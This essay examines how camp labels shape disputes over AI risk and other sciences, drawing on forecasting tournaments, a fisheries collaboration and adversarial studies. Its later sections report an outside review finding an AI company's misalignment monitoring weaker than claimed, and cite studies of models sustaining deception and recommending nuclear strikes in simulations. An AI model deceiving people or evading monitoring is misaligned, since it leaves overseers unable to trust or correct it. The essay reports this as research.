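The skeptics gave about a 30% chance of disaster over a thousand years, and the concerned group gave about 40%. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks. Much of their disagreement was about how soon such systems would become dangerous. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic expected this by 2450. Forecasts for the year 3023 are close to guesswork, as many participants admitted, but they show that the label "skeptic" described a person's answer to one question with one deadline.

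None of this shows that the group names did harm. Most participants said they were satisfied with the other group, though three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics. Every participant belonged to a camp, so the study had no comparison group. A future study could hide the group names and starting forecasts from half the participants and see whether they changed their forecasts more than the other half.

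Rosenberg and colleagues think that deeper differences in outlook explain part of the deadlock. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted predictions that depended on a long chain of events. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals had died out after a more intelligent species arrived, and thought that survival would also depend on a long chain of things going right. A few weeks of conversation gave neither group much new evidence about which starting point was better, so Bayesians with such different priors might also have continued to disagree widely.

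### Whose forecasts have done better so far?

A good forecasting record would be a reason to trust one group over the other, and the 2022 tournament has begun to show how accurate each group was. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of AI systems.

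| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Treating the two columns as rival theories of AI progress makes each ratio a likelihood ratio in favour of the specialists, and the product of the ratios is about 65. That would be strong evidence if the four results were independent, but language models improving faster than people expected could explain all four. An observer who had trusted both groups equally should now lean towards the specialists on the speed of AI progress, but by much less than 65 to 1.

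Predicting that AI will cause extinction is a much stronger claim than predicting that it will become very capable. The skeptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI this century but doubted that it would kill everyone. The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about long-term risks across all the tournament's participants.

The specialists were no more accurate than the superforecasters overall, and the two groups' accuracy was nearly identical on questions in the specialists' own fields. The specialists predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Neither group can yet use its record to settle the argument about catastrophe.

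### What nine months of news did

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly collects predictions from AI scientists, other experts and superforecasters, without having them debate. In the summer of 2025, it asked them how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

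The panel answered the same question in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

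The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The level that superforecasters most often picked as most likely rose from 7 in 2025, when 38% chose it, to 8 in 2026, when 43% did.

On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than the experts do. In 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win a mathematical olympiad gold medal in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. The 2026 panel forecast when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. The panels and questions were different, but generalists clearly don't always expect slower progress than specialists.

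The studies are not similar enough to show that events persuade people where arguments fail. The 2023 researchers chose people because they disagreed strongly, whereas the panel recruited people for their expertise or forecasting record. The average changes on the panel were also small. About 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point.

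Most importantly, the panel's question was about AI's impact, which can be large without causing extinction. About 58% of the experts and 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. A superforecaster could move from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" and still give the same tiny probability of extinction as in 2022.

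## What keeps a dispute between camps open to evidence?

In fisheries research, the leaders of two hostile camps eventually wrote a paper together. Their quarrel began in November 2006, when Boris Worm, a marine ecologist at Dalhousie University in Canada, and several colleagues published an article in *Science* about the loss of biodiversity in the sea. They projected that every species people now fish could collapse by 2048. The date was a side note, according to Pacific Standard's *Can This Fishery Be Saved?*, but the press release featured it and journalists seized on it.

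Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, called the projection "alarmist and unfounded". The same month, in *Faith-based Fisheries*, Hilborn (2006) compared part of the field to believers in intelligent design, who settle on an idea and then look for data to support it. He accused *Science* and *Nature* of publishing papers about collapsing fisheries for their publicity value, after review by people who already believed the message. The essay does not mention the 2048 projection, but one of its four main examples was an earlier paper that Worm had co-written. Hilborn blamed editors and reviewers more than authors, and traced the trend back to a 1993 article he had co-written. Even so, a label like "faith-based" lets readers dismiss a whole group's papers without reading them.

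### What they agreed to measure

Later that year the two men debated on *On Point*, an American public radio programme. Worm told *The Coast* that on air they realised they agreed about more than they had thought, and that both wanted to end overfishing. They recruited 19 other fisheries scientists, ecologists, economists and modellers, who worked together for two years at a research centre in Santa Barbara, California. The National Science Foundation and the local university paid for the meetings, not the fishing industry or a conservation group.

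They first had to decide how to tell whether a fishery was in trouble. The 2006 article had counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell to 10% of historic levels. But a catch can fall because the fish have gone or because managers have cut the quota to let them recover, as Trevor Branch, a member of the joint group, pointed out in University of Washington's *Scientists compile most comprehensive look at fish stocks* (2009). Worm, Hilborn and colleagues (2009), in *Rebuilding Global Fisheries*, therefore relied mainly on estimates of biomass, the total weight of fish in the water. They counted a stock as collapsed when its biomass was below 10% of what it would be without fishing. They also calculated how hard people were fishing it:

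exploitation rate = catch in a year / biomass available that year

Suppose a stock would weigh 200,000 tonnes without fishing and now weighs 100,000. Boats used to land 20,000 tonnes a year, but managers have cut the quota to 1,500. The catch is now 7.5% of its old level, so the fishery has collapsed under the 2006 definition. The joint definition instead uses the stock's weight, which is 50% of its unfished level, and the exploitation rate, which has fallen from 20% to 1.5%. One camp would therefore see a disaster where the other saw a successful rescue, and more catch data could not have settled the disagreement.

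Much of the biomass data already existed, but it belonged to many agencies, and the group had to ask permission to use it. The group found estimates of both biomass and exploitation rate for 166 stocks. The target in the table is the biomass that gives the largest catch a stock can sustain.

| State of the stock | Share of stocks |
|---|---|
| At or above the target | 37% |
| Below the target, with fishing light enough for recovery | 28% |
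| Below the target and still overfished | 35% |

About 14% of assessed stocks had collapsed by 2007, and the share was still rising. But in five of the ten ecosystems the group studied closely, fishing had recently become less intensive.

### What did each side concede?

Worm stopped using catches as the main measure of collapse, and the joint paper does not repeat the projection for 2048. He remained concerned, saying in *Imperiled Fisheries Make A Comeback, Study Shows* (Harris, 2009) that the trend of increasing collapses "still persists". But he also expressed hope, saying in UC Santa Barbara's *Scientists Document Prospects for Recovery of Fisheries, Call for More Global Action* that "our oceans are not a lost cause".

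Hilborn stressed that 63% of the stocks were below target and needed rebuilding. He also endorsed treating the largest sustainable catch, a traditional goal of fisheries management, as an upper limit instead of a target, a conclusion that conservationists welcomed. By his account, the whole group agreed that two-thirds of the fishing effort that produces the largest catch would still bring in 90% of that catch, with much less damage to the ecosystem.

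It is hard to say how much either man's beliefs changed, because neither had recorded how confident he was beforehand. Hilborn's essay had already acknowledged that some fisheries were depleted, so accepting that many stocks needed rebuilding may not have required him to change his mind much. They probably reconciled partly because they discovered that they had never disagreed as much as "alarmist" and "faith-based" implied. They had also volunteered to work together and got on well enough to start, so their success does not show how well the method would work for a more hostile pair.

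Dalhousie University's *Détente on the ocean leads to new hope for fisheries* (2009) is too generous in reporting that "both sides were actually right". Hilborn's camp had been right about catch data, and Worm's had been right that collapses were becoming more common.

### What stayed in dispute

The group could calculate how much catch people would give up to protect vulnerable species, but not whether they should. In its models of the ten ecosystems, the exploitation rate that produced the largest total catch averaged 16%. Keeping collapses below 10% of fished species required a rate of only about 4%. "As a scientist, I can tell you those are the tradeoffs," Hilborn told Pacific Standard, "but I can't tell you which one to do." Fisheries scientists tend to see fish as a resource, and marine ecologists tend to want the ecosystem as close to its natural state as possible, so they may choose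 different rates even if they accept the same figures.

The argument about catch data also continued, with a different opponent. In 2013 *Nature* published opposing articles by Hilborn and Branch and by Daniel Pauly of the University of British Columbia, who had praised the 2009 paper but had not co-written it. The University of Washington's *Using amount of fish caught as measure of fisheries health is misleading* (2013) sets out both cases. Branch said that judging stocks by catches alone was right only a third of the time. Pauly replied that 80% of maritime countries have no other data, and that their governments may stop collecting catch figures if they hear that the figures are of little use.

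Pauly put the cost of an expert assessment at $50,000 to millions of dollars per stock. Hilborn and Branch thought they could compile data for six to eight fisheries in each of another 40 countries for $20 million, or roughly $60,000 to $85,000 per fishery. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Hilborn and Branch were pricing the work of assembling information, much of it from existing surveys, while Pauly's higher figures included sending out research ships.

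The 2009 paper could not settle this, because most of its evidence came from closely managed fisheries in rich countries. The ten ecosystems it covered accounted for less than a quarter of the world's catch. The camps had agreed about places with good data and still disagreed about the rest.

### Three tests designed by opponents

The fisheries group mostly pooled data that other people had collected. Adversarial collaborations go further because the opponents agree on the method before anyone knows the result, which makes the result harder for the losing side to reject. Three recent examples outside AI risk had quite different effects on their participants.

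The clearest shift in experts' beliefs came in a dispute about how people judge crowds. Viewers tend to overestimate the percentage of minority faces in a display, and two camps of psychologists disagreed about whether they overestimate more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewer's community. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to extract each side's claims, identify where they conflicted and suggest experiments. The researchers refined the designs and ran two experiments, varying the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. Participants showed the extra overestimation, and the two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

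Mellers and colleagues did not compare this collaboration with one that used no AI, so the language models may have made no difference. The question was also unusually well suited to collaboration, because an experiment could give a yes-or-no answer within a reasonable time and nobody's political views depended on the result.

Consciousness researchers tested rival answers to a much larger question, how consciousness arises. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory (IIT), first proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that consciousness depends on how far the parts of a system form an integrated whole, and its supporters expect the relevant activity towards the back of the brain. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues had supporters of both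 theories register their predictions in advance, then recorded brain activity while 256 people looked at images (*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2025).

Some of each theory's predictions succeeded, but an important one failed. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, but the burst was mostly missing. IIT predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while the image was visible, but they did not. IIT's supporters admitted that the results did not support this prediction. But two of their other predictions had succeeded, and they concluded that the experiment corroborated their overall claim.

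If a prediction depends on a theory plus several assumptions about the brain, it can be reasonable to count its failure mostly against the assumptions. Each extra assumption therefore weakens the test. Opponents who want a result to change their minds should agree in advance how much each prediction matters to the theory.

### "Pseudoscience"

The same project also led to a quarrel over a label. The team announced its first results in June 2023 to wide press coverage. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT "pseudoscience", according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. The philosopher David Chalmers, who later co-authored the *Nature* paper, compared the word to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute" in a post that Down To Earth's *Nobody knows how consciousness works* reproduces.

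Both sides worried about people outside the field. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) reports that the signatories feared the theory would have harmful effects on clinical and ethical questions. Their critics feared that the accusation would discredit all research on consciousness, including work unrelated to IIT.

The letter's timing was awkward for the signatories because IIT's supporters had just taken part in a test that their theory could fail. The signatories could answer that locating brain activity does not test IIT's central claim about what consciousness is. IIT's supporters could try to meet this serious objection by proposing a better experiment. The label "pseudoscience" gives them no specific claim to respond to, and it gives everyone else a reason not to read the results. The letter came too late to affect the experiment's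 design, but it may well have affected how people received the paper two years later.

### Agreeing on the numbers but not on their meaning

The psychologists who worked with Bowes on political rigidity came from three camps. One held that conservatives are more rigid than liberals, another that the two are equally rigid, and a third that people at both extremes are the most rigid. They agreed on a measure and left the data analysis to a colleague who had not led research supporting any of the three positions. But they chose not to decide beforehand how large a difference would have to be to matter.

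Bowes and colleagues all accepted the same results. They found a tiny gap between conservatives and liberals, and they also found that people with more extreme views were slightly more rigid than moderates. On a scale from −100 to 100, someone one standard deviation more extreme than average updated 1 to 1.5 points less. Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that both camps could still claim support, the first because the differences between left and right mostly pointed the same way, and the second because those differences were so close to zero.

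The team had not agreed on how large a gap between conservatives and liberals would count as real, and this mattered more than it may seem. The gap was about a tenth of a standard deviation in each of the two studies. Combining the studies halved it, largely because the first had a higher proportion of conservatives and both groups updated more in it. If the team had set the threshold at a tenth of a standard deviation, the winner would have depended on whether they combined the studies.

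The team concluded that researchers, "including us", may need to update their beliefs, and should ask when ideology makes people rigid instead of who is more rigid. This is a notable admission from people who had built careers on different answers, although the paper does not report how far any of them changed their views. The team also warns that the method puts scientists who use it at a disadvantage, because collaborations between opponents tend to find small, complicated effects, while journals and universities reward big, simple ones.

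### Probabilities instead of camp names

Several of these practices could help people who disagree about AI risk. One is to replace "doomer" or "skeptic" with a claim and a probability, as the Forecasting Research Institute does in its surveys.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability describes the risk of AI catastrophe poorly. Probability works well for randomness, such as which face of a die will land upwards, but badly for ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the faces. Lohn thinks experts' uncertainty about AI catastrophes is mostly ignorance.

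Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six, though you might estimate one in three because that is the share among the sides you have seen. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, which measures the evidence for an outcome, and the upper figure Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it.

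An expert can express all this with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is 1 − N. In Lohn's examples, the ordinary probability is

probability = C / (C + N)

The first two rows below are Lohn's and describe two experts who each give a 25% probability. The third row applies the same method to a skeptic who gives 0.1%.

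| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Concerned, almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.997 |
| Skeptic, no ignorance | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.001 |

The experts in the last two rows appear to be 250 times apart, but they see the same tiny amount of evidence that a catastrophe will happen and disagree about how much evidence there is that it won't. That disagreement is much easier to discuss than which of them is a doomer, because the skeptic can list the reassuring evidence and the other expert can explain what is wrong with it.

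The table also shows that a probability can mean very little when someone knows almost nothing. If the expert in the second row found a little extra reassuring evidence, raising N from 0.003 to 0.019, the probability would drop from 25% to 5%, although ignorance would still be 0.98.

Lohn's method also gives analysts a sensible way to discount an expert they distrust. Suppose an expert gives 0.2 for C and 0.8 for N, and an analyst considers the expert only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies both numbers by 0.3, giving 0.06 and 0.24, and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance. Distrust makes the analyst less sure about both C and N, whereas some of O'Connor and Weatherall's simulated scientists treated a distrusted colleague's report as evidence for the opposite conclusion. But someone has to choose the 30%, and if an analyst bases it on the expert's camp, the label will again affect how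 much the expert's judgment counts.

Probabilities are still useful because researchers can score them against events, which is how superforecasters earned their reputation. A government also needs some estimate of how likely a harm is before it can weigh that harm against the cost of a precaution. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking about risk in the usual way but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. This would take very little extra effort. The proposal rests on argument and examples, so a good next step would be to ask both camps these questions and see whether the gap between them looks different.

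### Cruxes with dates

When opposing camps publish a question whose answer would change their minds, and a date for answering it, they commit to a test before they know who will win. Worm's projection of fisheries collapse had a date, but his and Hilborn's camps could still have disagreed in 2048 about whether it had come true. If governments had closed half the world's fisheries to let them recover, catch data would have shown a collapse in those fisheries even as their biomass recovered.

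A useful crux therefore has to specify the measure, who will do the measuring, and the deadline. Each person should also write down what they will believe after each possible result. Anthony Watts's promise to accept the Berkeley temperature results included no such terms, which left him free to object later to the period the team had studied.

In AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration came closest to this standard, although its participants expected even their best shared crux to close only about a twentieth of the gap between them. An answer that closes that much is still worth having if it arrives within a few years and is easy to obtain. The study is evidence that opponents can agree on questions, but not that committing to a question in public makes people more willing to change their minds. Public commitment could make someone who hates to lose less willing.

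### Judging arguments without names

Hiding an author's name prevents readers from reacting to it. Many machine-learning conferences already hide authors' names from reviewers. The best evidence that hiding names could help comes from the experiments on party logos and on economists' reactions to false attributions.

The economists agreed least with statements that had no name attached, so anonymity may make readers harsher towards everyone. It also hides useful information, such as whether an author has been right before or has an interest in the answer. Readers could score the argument first, then see the name and decide whether to change their score. Anyone checking for bias could compare the two scores.

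Anonymity will also fail when the text reveals the author's camp. A paper about instrumental convergence, for example, almost certainly comes from the safety camp. Someone would have to rewrite such arguments in neutral language before opponents could judge them blind, and the author would need to confirm that the new version was fair.

Hilborn proposed roughly the opposite for reviewers. He wanted journals to name the reviewers who recommend a paper, so that readers could see whether editors were relying on a small group of like-minded people. A journal could do both by hiding the authors' names from reviewers during review and naming the reviewers after publication. But a junior researcher who expected to be named might hesitate to approve a good paper from an unpopular camp.

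### Joint statements and mixed panels

Opponents in the AI debate have also written together. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems overtake humans within a few years, while the essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts slower change. Writers from both teams have issued a joint statement. This can correct a false impression that two camps agree on nothing. It also makes it harder for either side to caricature the other, since anyone can check what the other side has signed.

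Such a statement does much less than the fisheries paper to keep a dispute open to evidence, because listing points of agreement does not require anyone to look at new data. Worm and Hilborn found common ground during a single radio programme, then spent two years on an analysis that could have embarrassed either of them. Both sides may sign a joint statement only because it is vague, so its most valuable part is a precise account of what they still dispute.

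A mixed panel brings opponents together before they have decided anything. In the rigidity study, each psychologist could reject a measure as unfair, and only one measure passed. Neither side could complain afterwards that the other had rigged the test, but a veto this strong could leave a funding panel with only the safest proposals. The panel could instead let each member champion one project that the others dislike. Zollman's argument about temporary diversity supports this, because researchers learn more if somebody keeps testing the unpopular option.

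Mixed funding might also reassure readers. The fisheries group received public money. One of its sources of catch data, the Sea Around Us Project, received money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaigns for conservation. By contrast, Open Philanthropy both funded the 2023 collaboration on AI risk and recommended some of the concerned participants. A second funder with a different view could have recommended some of the skeptics.

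The evidence for mixed panels mostly shows that opponents can agree on a fair design. None of these projects compared a mixed panel with an ordinary one to see which funded better research or made its members more responsive to the results.

### Outside review of safety claims

AI companies publish their own assessments of how dangerous their systems are, and a reader who distrusts a company has little reason to believe its assessment. On 20 October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026.

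METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less credit than Anthropic did to the company's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also came to think, based on material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

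METR and Anthropic both concluded that the risk was low, but their reasons imply different forecasts. If the risk is low because of good safeguards, it could stay low as models improve, but if current models simply lack the ability to do harm, the next one could be dangerous even if nothing else changes. Someone sorting opinions into camps would put METR and Anthropic on the same side and miss this difference. Because the review separated the conclusion from the reasons for it, readers could see which future evidence should worry them.

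An outside reviewer can see only what the company shows it, and METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A reviewer that depends on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it, although METR evidently did not hesitate much here. Reviews would be more persuasive to both camps if a sceptic of AI risk and someone very worried about it each helped choose the questions.

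### What would be lost without labels?

People who want to change a policy need a name to organize under and a way to tell the public who opposes them. Labels also make these collaborations possible, since nobody could have assembled the rigidity team without knowing which psychologists had argued for which theory. But the labels in that study referred to hypotheses. A psychologist can abandon the "symmetry thesis" by writing a paper, whereas someone known as a denier has to persuade other people to stop using the word.

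A stronger objection is that polite language can hide a financial interest. In 2016 Greenpeace called Hilborn an "overfishing denier". Schick (2016), in *UW Fisheries Professor Targeted By Greenpeace Over Industry Funding*, reports the group's evidence that Hilborn had received more than $3.56 million from 69 fishing and seafood groups since 2003, over a fifth of his outside funding, and had not mentioned industry support in several publications. Hilborn replied that he disclosed funding when it was relevant, that much of the money came from community groups in Alaska, and that most of the industry money had paid for research on salmon in Bristol Bay. His project there had helped to oppose a proposed mine.

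The University of Washington and the journal *PNAS* both reviewed the complaint against Ray Hilborn and found that he had not broken their disclosure policies, according to an update to Thaler's *Six thoughts about Greenpeace's attack on Ray Hilborn* (2016). His compliance does not prove that those policies require enough disclosure. Greenpeace had a fair point about disclosure, and made it more carefully in a 2019 update to its *Overfishing Denier* (2016), where it acknowledged that a conflict of interest does not necessarily affect someone's conclusions.

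The word "denier" added nothing to that point and would have misled anyone who knew nothing else about Hilborn's papers, since he had co-led the study which found that 63% of assessed stocks needed rebuilding. Readers who knew about the $3.56 million could check his papers more carefully. Replacing labels with disclosed interests therefore makes it easier to hold a scientist to account, as long as someone enforces the disclosure.

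### Values and events too distant to test

No amount of evidence will settle some disagreements. Two people who accept the same estimate of AI risk may still disagree about how many years of medical progress they would give up to reduce it, just as Hilborn's camp and Worm's could choose different exploitation rates. Opponents can still work out together what would be lost under each choice. In the fisheries group's model of one fish community, any exploitation rate between about 25% and 60% gave at least 90% of the largest catch, but nearly half the species would collapse at 60%. Both camps could reject the top of that range without agreeing on how much to value a species.

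Human extinction is a different problem, because nobody could settle the argument after it happened. Fisheries researchers could replace a forecast for 2048 with something they could measure every year. Worm called the exploitation rate "the ultimate driver of depletion and collapse", and decades of data link it to what happens to fish stocks. AI researchers can also measure possible warning signs, such as deception. Lohn mentions a study in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and another in which models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. But without a record of past AI catastrophes, researchers can't measure how far such behaviour raises the risk of one. Two camps could agree on how often a model deceives people and still differ 250-fold in their estimates of the risk by 2100.
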